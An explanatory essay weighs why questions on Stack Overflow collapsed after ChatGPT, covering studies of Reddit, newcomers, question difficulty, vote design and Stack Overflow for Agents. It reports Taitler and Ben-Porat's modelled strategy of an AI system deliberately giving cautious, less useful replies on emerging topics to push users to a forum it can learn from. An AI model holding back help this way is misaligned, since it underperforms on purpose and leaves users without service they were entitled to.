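The evidence from individual users is weaker. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Stack Overflow's May 2023 survey to compare ChatGPT users with similar developers who did not use it. The ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week, or 2.7% in relative terms. A difference that small could not produce a 25% fall. But a survey advertised on Stack Overflow misses people who had already left, and its question measured how often people contribute, not how many posts they write.

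### Why Reddit looks different

If people in general had stopped asking strangers for help, participation on Reddit should have fallen too. Ibrahim and Zaki studied Reddit communities where people seek facts or advice on subjects such as law, personal finance and technical support. They compared these with hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot can't replace. To account for seasonal changes, they compared December 2022 through May 2023 with the same months a year earlier.

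Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% interval runs from a 3.4% fall to a rise of about 14%, so it excludes the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn found and any fall close to the size of Stack Overflow's.

Ibrahim and Zaki also calculate that their design would reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more, so it would often miss a smaller one. This is consistent with the 3.4%, because the 14% describes the design before anyone sees the data, while the 3.4% depends on the result, which happened to be a rise and so was far from a large fall.

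The bigger danger is drift, since communities grow and shrink at different rates for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for it by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on 66 earlier dates. At those dates, informational communities seemed to change by anything from −12% to +10%, although the true effect was zero. If they had been drifting upwards in 2023 as fast as at the most extreme of these dates, the true effect behind the observed 5.1% rise would be a fall of about 4%, which is still only half of Gao and Hahn's figure.

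The false dates also show that an existing decline can be mistaken for substitution, meaning users putting their questions to an AI system instead of the community. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years. Chatbots are good at simple explanations, which makes the mistake easy to make. Stack Overflow was also shrinking before ChatGPT, so its decline could be misread in the same way. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked for this by allowing each site its own trend, and their estimate held up.

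Machine-generated posts could have hidden a fall in posting by people on Reddit. Using detection software, Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the machine-written share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have had to be about 5 points to hide an 8.3% fall. They found no extra rise in the machine-written share of comments, where the answers are, but the software could barely recognise comments by some of the newer models.

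Over the longer period from 2021–22 to 2024–25, posts in the informational communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby ones. During that time, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began putting AI summaries above its search results, so Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT.

Programming suits language models unusually well, but few of these communities are about it. Burtch and colleagues' result is therefore more telling, because Reddit's developer communities serve many of the same people as Stack Overflow and had the same chatbot available. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people go to Reddit partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot can't supply. But their Reddit data also includes news and arguments, so the total could hide a loss of questions. They also compared each community with itself a year earlier, so a community that would otherwise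 have grown could lose some questions and still look steady.

### Did the questions that chatbots can answer disappear first?

Language models should replace the most posts on topics where they were trained on the most examples. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that programming languages with more projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lost more posts, with a correlation of −0.45. Python and JavaScript had some of the largest declines. Posts about CUDA, which programmers use to run AI software on graphics cards, seemed to increase slightly, although the change could be due to chance.

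Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex. The most common topics before ChatGPT lost share, while the rarest gained share.

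These are shares of a total that was falling sharply. If Python is representative of the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen by 89%, from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 (15% of about 109,000) to roughly 1,800 in December 2025 (54% of about 3,300), and basic questions by more than 99%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but on these estimates most advanced questions have disappeared too. The same caveat applies to the company's remark that developers now ask more advanced questions.

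Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions is concentrated in topics with plenty of training data, but their numbers support this less well. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week under common tags and 0.11 under rare ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, and the estimates for rare tags are bound to be noisier because those tags cover very few questions.

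The site's own archive is also fullest on common topics. Somebody with a basic Python problem can find an old answer there or ask a chatbot, so either could explain a fall in such questions. Han and colleagues found no similar shift between common and rare topics from 2019 to 2022. This favours the chatbot explanation, because the archive was already filling up in those years. But they had no comparison site, so they can't rule out other changes around the time the chatbot arrived.

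### After the first six months

The comparisons used in 2023 soon were no longer valid, because models improved at mathematics and became available in Russia and China. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore did not extend their estimate beyond May 2023. Most of the collapse came after that date, and the evidence about its cause is mainly its timing.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools each year. We can test whether substitution is large enough to explain the fall by assuming that everyone who used these tools stopped asking questions and that everyone else followed the slower trend from before 2022.

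| Year | Developers using AI tools | Questions expected from the rest | Actual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 690,000 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 62% | 430,000 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 79% | 220,000 | 109,000 |

The assumption is far too strong for 2023, when ChatGPT users in the survey contributed almost as often as other people. The rough match in the first two years could be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that enough developers had adopted AI tools by 2024 to account for a fall of this size, if most of them took their questions to those tools.

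The actual total for 2025 was half of what the calculation allows. Developers who don't use AI tools may also have stopped using the site because fewer people were there to answer, or developers who do use them may already have been the most frequent askers.

### What was already going wrong

ChatGPT came too late to explain why the site stopped growing in 2014 or why it shrank after 2018. The most common explanation is how the site treated newcomers. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, then a vice-president of the company, wrote that "too many people experience Stack Overflow as a hostile or elitist place". *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* blames moderation that became more efficient in 2014. A newcomer's question might be closed within minutes as a duplicate, with a link to an eight-year-old thread about a somewhat different problem. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users,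 which found that 49% were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

Hostility and strict closure are separate complaints, since a volunteer can close a question politely, but the person who asked it may still find the closure hostile.

Wikipedia had gone through something similar several years earlier. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) studied why the number of active editors on the English-language version had been falling since 2007. They found that experienced editors and their semi-automatic tools were rejecting more of newcomers' work, even though well-meaning newcomers had not become much rarer. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The quality controls the community had built to cope with a large influx of new editors then helped to stop its growth.

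Stack Overflow's timing fits this pattern quite well. Its strictness probably also lowers the question count directly, because closed questions are likely candidates for deletion. But the site was already strict in 2022, and nothing in the counts suggests that it became strict enough in 2023 to cut questions by 41% in a year.

The growing archive would also have reduced the number of new questions, because the site closes duplicates and already holds about 24 million questions. For example, if the archive had answers to half of programmers' problems in 2012 and to 80% in 2018, the share left to ask about would drop from 50% to 20%, and the same number of problems would produce 60% fewer new questions. jpluimers adds that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade, which leaves fewer beginners' questions that nobody has asked.

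To the extent that people ask less because the archive already answers their questions, the fall is a sign of success, and readers should keep visiting. In the exchange over its traffic, the company seems to have put the drop in visits at only about 5%, although the reader who replied doubted the figure. But an archive fills up gradually, so this could not by itself explain a 73% fall in questions in one year.

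Programmers also found other places to ask. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions videos and groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram. Developers began joining these groups around 2020 because they were more relaxed about questions. jpluimers also points to discussions on GitHub. The timing matches the faster decline between 2020 and 2022, but it is hard to say how many questions moved, since search engines don't index many of these chats.

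These older problems may also have made the chatbot's effect worse. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to somebody, but trouble and embarrassment reduce that to 6 on a strict site and 9 on a friendly one. If the next best option is worth 3, the person will use either site. A chatbot worth 7 will draw them away from the strict site but not the friendly one. The strict site loses this person only because of both its strictness and the chatbot, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them. This may partly explain why Reddit's developer communities held up.

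Wikipedia is also strict, yet Ibrahim and Zaki cite research that found ChatGPT had only limited effects on contributions to it. Wikipedia editors mostly aren't trying to solve a problem of their own, so a chatbot that answers questions doesn't remove their reason for contributing. On Stack Overflow, the chatbot removes the asker's reason to post a question, which leaves volunteers with fewer questions to answer.

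### Where volume incentives fit

Stack Overflow stopped growing under rules that held volume down. It halved the reward for questions in 2010 and spent the following years closing duplicates and weak questions. The company restored the old reward some time after 2018, and yearly questions still fell by 29% between 2018 and 2022. This record doesn't look like the simplest account of how rewards for posting more could ruin the site, in which posts multiply while their quality falls, and people then leave in disgust.

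The volume of posts may have reduced participation indirectly. In *Why Is Stack Overflow Failing?*, Srba and Bieliková (2016) described a site where a growing share of questions failed and a growing number of users left. They blamed an influx of poor questions, along with "reputation collectors", who answer as many questions as they can for the points. Their answers give people who post careless questions a reason to come back. If experienced users responded by closing questions more strictly, and that drove newcomers away, then rewards for answering contributed to the decline even though the number of posts was no longer rising. The Wikipedia study supports the last step, but it provides no evidence about the effect of rewards because Wikipedia doesn't award its editors points.

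Growth can also cause trouble without any bad reward. Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2018), in *The Size Conundrum*, modelled Stack Exchange sites as markets and found that a formula economists use for factories described them best. For answers it has roughly the form

answers = k × (questions)ᵃ × (answerers)ᵇ

where k, a and b are constants for each site. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. A site that doubles both its questions and its answerers gets 2 to the power 0.9, or about 1.87 times as many answers, so each question gets 7% fewer. With ten times as many of both, each question gets 21% fewer. Dev and colleagues found that on many of the sites, measures of health such as the share of questions with an accepted answer got worse as the number of participants grew.

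Size is probably not Stack Overflow's main problem, because a site hurt by its size should become healthier as it shrinks. With the same numbers, a site that lost nine-tenths of its questions and answerers would have about 26% more answers per question. On jpluimers's chart, answers per question were falling between 2018 and 2020, after the site had stopped growing. The formula allows for this if answerers leave faster than askers, but a smaller crowd doesn't explain why they leave.

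The number of questions asked each year fell by 1.23 million between 2022 and 2025. If the decline from before ChatGPT had continued, it would have accounted for 290,000 to 520,000 of that drop, or 24% to 42%. That is a rough upper limit on how much of the drop bad incentives could explain, and some of it would be due to unfriendliness, strict closure of questions, an archive that already answered many questions, and rival sites. Bad incentives could explain more only if they also made people more willing to leave once a chatbot was available.

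## Who left, who stayed, and what happened to quality

Experts may be more willing to leave a site once its votes and reputation scores stop distinguishing them from everyone else. If anyone can post a polished answer in seconds, an expert's careful answer stands out less and earns less recognition. Some experts then stop answering. The remaining answers are worse on average. Votes also become less reliable, because experts are the most likely to notice a subtle mistake. The remaining experts then get even less recognition, and more of them leave.

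The damage from such a loop depends on how strongly each round affects the next. Suppose polished, low-effort answers reduce experts' recognition by 10%, and the resulting departures reduce the remaining experts' recognition by another 4%. If every later round is also 0.4 times the size of the one before, the total loss levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17%. The loop makes the damage two-thirds worse but does not destroy the site. Losses would keep growing without leveling off only if each round were at least as large as the last.

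### Ching's "signal compression"

Kenny Ching, a researcher at Auckland University's business school, argues that experts are leaving Stack Overflow because AI makes expert and non-expert answers look alike, so people who spent years acquiring expertise get less credit for it. Ching's working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, calls this "signal compression". According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. Less established contributors tended to leave first, but after 2022 the departure rate among high-reputation users rose steadily toward the rate for the others.

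In InfrastructureNews's account, Ching inferred why people left from data on who left and when. The data didn't include how much recognition experts were getting or how many machine-generated answers they were competing with.

Galdin and Silbert measured the link between effort and signal among job applicants. Before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent applications with a stronger signal. In applications written with the site's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, though the signal was stronger than before at every level of effort. Employers could no longer tell from an application how hard the applicant had worked on it. This shows that compression can happen, but job applicants can't respond by giving up on work altogether, as volunteers can.

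The closest measurement on Stack Overflow suggests the opposite. Kim and colleagues found that habitual answerers had a larger share of their answers accepted after ChatGPT's release. But these users also wrote fewer answers, so they probably had fewer accepted in total. The public data also gave Kim and colleagues no usable vote history, so experts could have had a larger share of their answers accepted while receiving fewer upvotes.

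If recognition did fall, some people would plausibly stop answering. In Jiang's experiment, one unexpected upvote led more people to answer again. But high-reputation users had other reasons to leave.

One possible explanation for the departures is that there were fewer questions to answer. Any study of departures has to count people as gone after some period without posting, and such gaps are more common when questions are scarce. Someone who answers twice a month on average, at random times, has about a 0.25% chance of going three months without posting. If questions in their subject fall by three-quarters and they still answer the same share, the chance rises to 22%. A researcher using a three-month cut-off would record many more departures, even though these people are as willing to answer as before.

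Some members also left the network over the quarrel with the company, as Wu and colleagues report. If Ching's 17 months extend past June 2023, they include the moderators' strike, which involved many of the most committed users. Some people may also dislike talking to machines. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) reports that in discussions on Stack Exchange before the bans on AI content, users worried about both unreliable answers and losing the value of dealing with real people.

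The narrowing gap between the two groups needs less explanation than the acceleration. Suppose half of a group of newcomers are casual visitors, 20% of whom leave each month, and the other half are committed users, 2% of whom leave each month. The group first loses 11% of its members a month. A year later, most of the casual visitors have gone and the group loses only 3.4% a month, even though nobody's habits have changed. If Ching followed a fixed set of people, this alone would bring the newcomers' rate down towards the experts', but it wouldn't explain why the experts' own rate rose.

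A better test would compare subject areas. If compression is causing experts to leave, they should leave fastest from the areas where machine-generated answers are most common, even when the number of questions holds steady.

### The newcomers who did not come back

Junlei Du and four co-authors at Beijing Normal University found that most of the loss was among newcomers. Their preprint, *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, appeared in August 2026, and SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes it in detail. The researchers followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025 and sorted them by how easily a machine could produce the kind of knowledge they offer. The table shows the share of newcomers who were still active a year after joining. The last column is calculated from the other two.

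| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Du and co-authors see a gradient, with bigger losses where knowledge is easier to codify. The gradient appears in percentage points, but in relative terms the physics and cooking sites lost about the same share of their newcomers, and only the two computing sites stand out. That still fits the idea that people with coding questions had the best alternative.

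Retention hardly changed among regular users. On the computing sites, it fell from 57.7% to 54.1% for users with ten or more interactions, a drop that was not statistically significant. On the cooking and travel sites, it rose.

Part of the apparent conflict with Ching's result comes from how the change is calculated. The same figures can be written as departures. On the computing sites, the share of regulars who left rose from 42.3% to 45.9%, an increase of 8.5%. The share of newcomers who left rose from 88.5% to 94.0%, an increase of 6.2%. Nearly nine in ten newcomers were already leaving, so their rate had little room to grow. Researchers using the same data will therefore find that newcomers were hit hardest if they report how many people stay, but can find that regulars were if they report the relative increase in departures.

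That doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. Ching found a clear acceleration among established users, while the change among Du's regulars could be due to chance. Stack Overflow is not one of Du's seven sites, and it had the ban, the strike and many more high-reputation users who could leave.

Other studies also found, as Du did, that less committed users left in greater numbers. The European's *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find* describes research by Gutt in which questions from casual users fell by 18%, while those from intensive and top users fell less. *Engagement or Entanglement* reports that users with less expertise posted fewer questions and answers on a leading question-and-answer site.

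A site that loses newcomers can also lose its experts, though more slowly. SmarterArticles points out that most experts on Stack Exchange began by asking a basic question. The connected core of the Data Science site shrank from 70 users in 2019 to 4 in 2024, although regulars were about as likely to stay as before. If a group of 70 regulars kept between 54% and 58% of its members each year and recruited nobody, three to five would remain after five years. Recruitment didn't actually stop in 2019, and "core" and "regular" are different measures, so the close match with the site's decline is partly luck. But the calculation shows how quickly a group with ordinary turnover shrinks when nobody replaces the people who leave.

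Such a decline could sustain itself even if votes were perfectly accurate and no one felt unrecognised. People take their first questions to a chatbot, so fewer of them become experts on the site, and the site has fewer good answers to attract the next newcomers.

Du and co-authors also examined who answers whom. On the computing sites, the network split into more separate clusters, and the average number of steps between users grew. If people mostly meet others in their own cluster, fewer outsiders read each answer and might catch a mistake. The change may be a side effect of size, because sparse networks split more easily, and activity on these sites fell by about 80% from its 2020 peak. The cooking and travel sites lost about 40% of their activity, and their networks kept the same structure. Connections became more evenly spread among the remaining users rather than concentrated in a small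 elite.

### Ethereum: an expert exit before ChatGPT

A site can also lose its experts before chatbots could plausibly be the cause. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) covers all 54,637 questions posted from 2016 to 2025 on the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. The last column below is the product of the two before it, so it is approximate.

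| Year | Questions | Accepted answers | Share by users with 10,000+ reputation | Accepted answers by those users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 2,097 | 48.5% | about 1,000 |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 1,484 | 53.5% | about 790 |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 2,741 | 10.9% | about 300 |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 721 | 9.0% | about 65 |
| 2025 | 873 | 212 | 23.6% | about 50 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of accepted answers by top users fell by around 60%, even though the number of questions more than doubled. ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of 2022, too late to have caused much of the decline.

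Top users had fewer answers accepted in 2025 than in 2024. Their share of accepted answers rose only because everyone else's total fell faster, so a researcher with only the percentages could wrongly conclude that the experts were coming back.

The data don't identify individual users, so the early fall might come from a few very prolific people losing interest. Reputation was also recorded when Abdelaziz downloaded the data, so people who answered in 2016 had had longer to reach 10,000 points. That can't be the whole explanation, since the share was higher in 2020 than in 2016. Changes in Ethereum's price also make the trends harder to interpret. Questions fell by 64% in the cryptocurrency downturn of 2018 to 2020, and a second downturn began in 2022, around when chatbots arrived.

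The changes in the answers look, at first, like the later part of the loop. Among questions that got an answer, the share with an accepted one fell from 50.4% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2021, just as the number of experts was falling. By 2025 it was 35.2%, and the median wait for a first answer had risen from 2.6 hours in 2020 to 12.8 hours. Du and co-authors also found waits two to five hours longer on all three groups of sites they studied.

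But the askers also changed. People with fewer than 100 reputation points asked 41% of Ethereum questions before 2023 and 66% afterwards, and they accept answers much less often. Abdelaziz calculates that this shift accounts for up to 59% of the fall in acceptance. The true figure is probably lower, because recent askers have had less time to earn points. Some askers may also have left a good answer unaccepted because a chatbot had already solved the problem.

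Nearly two-thirds of the answered questions from 2025 have no green tick to show readers which answer worked, compared with two-fifths of those from 2016.

The rise in low-reputation askers is compatible with Du's finding that first-time askers became a smaller share of all askers, because the two measures count different people. Someone who has asked five questions and earned no votes is a low-reputation asker but no longer a first-time one. Du's sites also did not include Ethereum.

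### The questions got harder

In several studies of Stack Overflow, the average question became more demanding after ChatGPT's release. Xue and colleagues found that the remaining questions were more complex and of higher quality on average, according to Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research*.

Helic and Santos, in *Stack Overflow is not dead yet*, looked at about six million posts from the two years to May 2023. They compared the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. They trained a model to rate each question's difficulty and also measured the length of the text and code.

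By the end of the period, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation and answers by 5%. These effects are small. If lengths followed a bell curve, a random question from after the change would be longer than a random earlier one about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The larger effects in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) are 21% of a standard deviation for the length of Python code and 11% for the difficulty of Java questions. The Python effect corresponds to about 56% on the same scale. However, the data end six months after ChatGPT's release, and Han and colleagues found a much bigger shift towards advanced questions over three years.

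Simin Li and Neha Sharma measured novelty in about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, counting a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share since at least 2020.

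A question with a new combination of tags isn't necessarily hard, since a beginner can use two tools that nobody has tagged together. But each combination can be new only once, so new combinations should become rarer as the archive grows, yet they became more common.

The increase in novel questions did not last. The rise of 1,672 a month was 3.9%, which implies about 44,500 novel questions a month after the release. In 2025 the whole site received about 9,000 questions a month. Even if all of them had been novel, the number of novel questions would have fallen by about four-fifths.

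### A better average without better work

Average question quality can rise because people write better questions or because the worse questions disappear. Suppose a site gets 1,000 questions, each scored for quality from 0 to 10. The table shows two ways the average could rise from 4.9 to 6.0.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700, each scoring 4 | 300, each scoring 7 | 4.9 |
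| If people stop posting | 100, each scoring 4 | 200, each scoring 7 | 6.0 |
| If everyone improves | 700, each scoring 5.1 | 300, each scoring 8.1 | 6.0 |

The second row shows the effect of selection, since nobody has improved but the site has lost most of its easy questions and a third of its hard ones. To separate selection from improvement, a researcher can apply the later scores to the original mix of 70% easy and 30% hard questions. This gives 4.9 for the second row, which means no improvement, and 6.0 for the third. Abdelaziz used the same method to estimate how much the change in askers mattered on the Ethereum site.

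Li and Sharma's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Working back from their percentages, the site would have had about 79,600 questions a month on existing topics and 42,900 novel ones without ChatGPT, which makes novel questions 35.0% of the total. With the changes they estimate, the share is 39.2%. If the existing topics had shrunk and the number of novel questions had stayed the same, the share would have been 38.3%. So about four-fifths of the rise comes from ordinary questions disappearing. The remaining fifth is a real increase in novel questions, at least in those first months. (This uses average effects, so the rise is smaller than the 8.6 points that Li and Sharma report at four months.)

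Following the same people doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who used to post three easy questions and a hard one might now ask a chatbot the easy ones and post only the hard one. The average difficulty of their questions goes up, though their hard questions are no better. Gutt's results fit this pattern, since casual users asked more complex questions after ChatGPT's release, while the complexity and originality of committed users' posts didn't change. Gutt suggests that casual users mainly want an answer and take the easier problems to ChatGPT, whereas committed users also come for the community. If chatbots had generally helped people ask better questions, committed users' questions should have improved too, unless they were already about as good as those users could make them.

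Kim and colleagues write that habitual answerers "increasingly asked about novel and emerging topics" after ChatGPT's release. Of the questions these people asked, 3.3% had a tag that first appeared after the release, compared with 1.9% for habitual askers. Because these tags didn't exist before the release, there is no earlier figure to compare with. The gap shows that the two groups had different interests, but those interests may have always been different.

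Selection can also make answers look worse. Suppose 50% of answers to easy questions are accepted, and 30% of answers to hard ones. With the original mix in the table and one answer per question, 44% of answers are accepted. If only 100 easy questions and 200 hard ones remain, the figure falls to 37%. Losing easy questions therefore makes the questions look better and the answers look worse, even though everyone who stayed behaves as before.

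A shift in topics doesn't seem to explain the fall in acceptance on the Ethereum site. Abdelaziz had a language model sort the questions into 22 topics and found that the changing mix accounted for only 0.08 points of the 9.40-point fall. Questions within each topic may still have become harder, which the topic labels wouldn't show.

It is therefore still uncertain whether the answers got better or worse. They became slightly longer on Stack Overflow, and after the ban they also received more upvotes, as *Unraveling the Impact* found. On the Ethereum site, answers arrived later and fewer were accepted. These are all quality signals or side effects, and none involved an expert checking whether answers to similar questions were as likely to be right in 2025 as in 2020. The loop's most important claim, that answers get worse when experts leave, has not been tested that way.

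### A forum and an AI system that learns from it

AI companies have an interest in the forum too, because they train their models on what its members write. Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that people say these systems can't improve without human data, while "they're thinning the source that created them". In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), Boaz Taitler and Omer Ben-Porat model users who choose between a forum, which is more useful when more people take part, and an AI system that depends on the forum for training data. They prove that the AI system can leave every user worse off than if it had never existed. The title refers to a result about traffic, that a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

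A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the forum is worth 10 to each person when everyone uses it, and proportionally less when fewer do. A new AI system, trained on the forum's archive, is worth 12. Everyone switches and is better off for a while. But nobody now writes answers about new software, so the system's knowledge goes out of date and its value drops to 8. People would prefer the old forum at 10, but anyone who goes back alone finds it empty. They all stay with the AI system and are worse off than when they started, even though each person made a sensible choice at every step.

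The result depends on the AI system getting worse as people stop using the forum. So far, coding assistants have instead become much more accurate during the same years that questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply. Developers can also train these models on public code, official documentation and the results of running programs. The forum may matter more for problems that none of these sources cover, such as an undocumented fault in a new release. The models might also have improved even faster with more human answers.

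In a later paper, *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), Taitler and Ben-Porat consider a remedy in which the AI system deliberately gives cautious or less useful replies to questions about emerging topics, so that people take those questions to the forum. The system can then learn from the forum members' answers. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that this can raise both the company's revenue and users' welfare in the long run, even though users get worse service at first.

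Competition would make the strategy hard to sustain. A company that holds back immediately loses customers to rivals that don't, and any rival that can read or license the forum's answers gains just as much from them. A company with most of the market, or exclusive access to the forum, would have a better reason to try it.

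## Designs that reward checking instead of writing

Taitler and Ben-Porat's AI system would depend on forum members to answer questions about new software. Someone also has to check whether those answers are right, but most question-and-answer sites give points for writing an answer and none for testing one. A site can try to make careless answers less rewarding or votes more accurate. It can also reward checking directly, which Stack Overflow began trying in June 2026 on a separate site for AI agents.

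### Limits and penalties

A limit on posting is meant to discourage people from writing many quick answers. In the earlier example, the contributor spent 3.3 minutes writing each answer and wrote about 11 in an hour. Suppose the site allowed only five an hour. Someone who would have stayed the full hour anyway would spend two minutes finding each question and ten minutes writing each answer. Readers would gain about 43 an hour instead of 18, roughly what the ideal charge per answer achieves, and nobody would lose points.

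The limit works less well if the contributor has a better use for the time. If a minute elsewhere is worth one point, the contributor stops writing after 6.9 minutes, when another minute would add less than a point, and readers gain 30. If it is worth 1.4 points, the contributor stops after 3.6 minutes and readers gain only 10. That is worse than having no limit, because the site gets fewer answers and they are hardly better than before.

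There is little direct evidence on posting limits. Stack Overflow lengthened the wait between new users' first posts while also banning ChatGPT answers, so it is unclear how much of the later fall in posts was due to the longer wait. People can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. If each account is limited to five answers an hour, someone with six accounts can still post 30.

A daily cap on points limits the reward without limiting how much people post. Stack Overflow's cap mostly affects users whose old answers are very popular, and a careless contributor would seldom reach it. The cap slows down the voting rings that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, though a ring can spread its votes over several days.

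Penalties work only if somebody finds the bad answers. Microsoft takes back the points from a deleted post and deducts another 10. If a careless answer usually gets one upvote, worth 5 points there, posting such answers gains points on average unless moderators delete at least a third of them. Moderators who are short of time may not delete that many, and new users have no points to lose.

### Hiding the score

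Herding needs a different remedy, because it distorts votes even when people post at a sensible rate. In the earlier example with ten readers for each of two answers, one early upvote on the poor answer left the good one ahead only 36% of the time, because later readers followed the score they saw. If the site hid the scores until everyone had voted, the early upvote would still count but wouldn't influence later readers, and the good answer would lead 60% of the time.

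Muchnik and colleagues found in an experiment that early upvotes raised later ratings, but they did not test whether hiding scores would prevent this. Hiding scores for a day would do little harm on a site where people find answers through search engines for years. But hiding them until ten people had voted would hide many scores on Stack Overflow permanently, because many answers there never get more than one upvote.

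A site could deal with the race to answer first by holding all answers back for half an hour and then showing them in random order. A slower, better answer would then be as likely to appear first as a quick one. But askers would have to wait, and many of them used to get an answer much sooner. Neither change would do much about voting rings, because friends can upvote each other without seeing a score.

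### Giving some votes more weight

Most sites count every vote equally, although some voters know far more than others. When people choose independently between a good answer and a poor one, the best weight for each vote is

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that this voter picks the good answer. Someone who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. The expert should therefore prevail against five ordinary voters who disagree. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so an upvote from that person should count against an answer. In principle, this would repair the case where most voters prefer the poor answer because it reads better.

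The site needs a way to estimate p. If it measures how often a voter agrees with the final ranking, a user who always upvotes the leading answer will build up an excellent record without reading anything. Using reputation instead would give more power to people with one famous post or many years on the site. Expertise in one subject also may not help in another. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) raise this problem in *AgentReputation* for AI agents that sell software work, whose competence at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to the next.

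Records also go out of date. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, a platform where AI agents rate data sources and tools and submit evidence with each rating. It scores them with a "Beta model", which in its simplest form estimates the chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

Three successes out of three give a score of 0.80, while 90 out of 100 give 0.89, so a short perfect record can score lower than a long good one. Cairn also gives older ratings less weight. Suppose 40 agents reported that a fix worked, and after a software update five report that it fails. Counting all the reports equally gives 0.87. If the old reports count only a quarter as much, the score is 0.65, which gives readers some warning.

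Chard tested Cairn in simulations that included lying and collusion. That is a reasonable start, but real users who cheat can study a scoring rule and adapt to it.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can carry out a task, such as fixing a bug, with little supervision. Agents often solve the same problem separately and lose the solution when the session ends. In Stack Overflow's example, an agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes on a bug that another agent in London solved five minutes earlier. Agents can share such solutions on Stack Overflow for Agents, which has been in beta since 10 June 2026.

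An agent searches the site before it starts work on a problem. If it finds nothing useful and solves the problem itself, it can draft a "TIL" ("today I learned"), which records how it tracked down one fault, or a "blueprint", which describes a design for a whole class of systems. It can also post a question that it couldn't solve. Other agents that try the advice then report what happened. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) lists the three possible reports: the advice worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work. The site gives these reports more weight than votes. It doesn't mark a single accepted answer with a green tick, because it is meant to show what several agents have tried and under what conditions.

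Stack Overflow promises in its announcement that "verification, not creation" earns reputation, but it tells agents that useful posts can earn reputation too. Both can be true if a post earns points only after other agents have confirmed it. The flat reward for posting would then be close to zero, but agents would still have a reason to write.

The design's main strength is that agents check answers in the course of other work. A person who wants to vote responsibly on an ordinary Stack Overflow answer has to spend several minutes testing code they may not need. An agent that has just used a fix has already tested it and can report the result in seconds. But agents only report on problems they encounter, so a post about a rare fault may not get its first report for a long time.

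Reports also suit some kinds of post better than others, because an agent can often tell within minutes whether a bug fix worked, but a design may take months to show its faults. Stack Overflow holds blueprints to the highest standard because a bad one can mislead every agent that builds that kind of system. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a podcast episode from 2 December 2026, agents use TILs and blueprints more than questions and answers. The site has also added "playbooks".

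There are few public figures on use. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people were eventually registering agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. Without the earlier rate, we can't tell how many agents that is. The figure also counts registrations, and an agent can register without ever posting or testing anything.

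### What the human owners add

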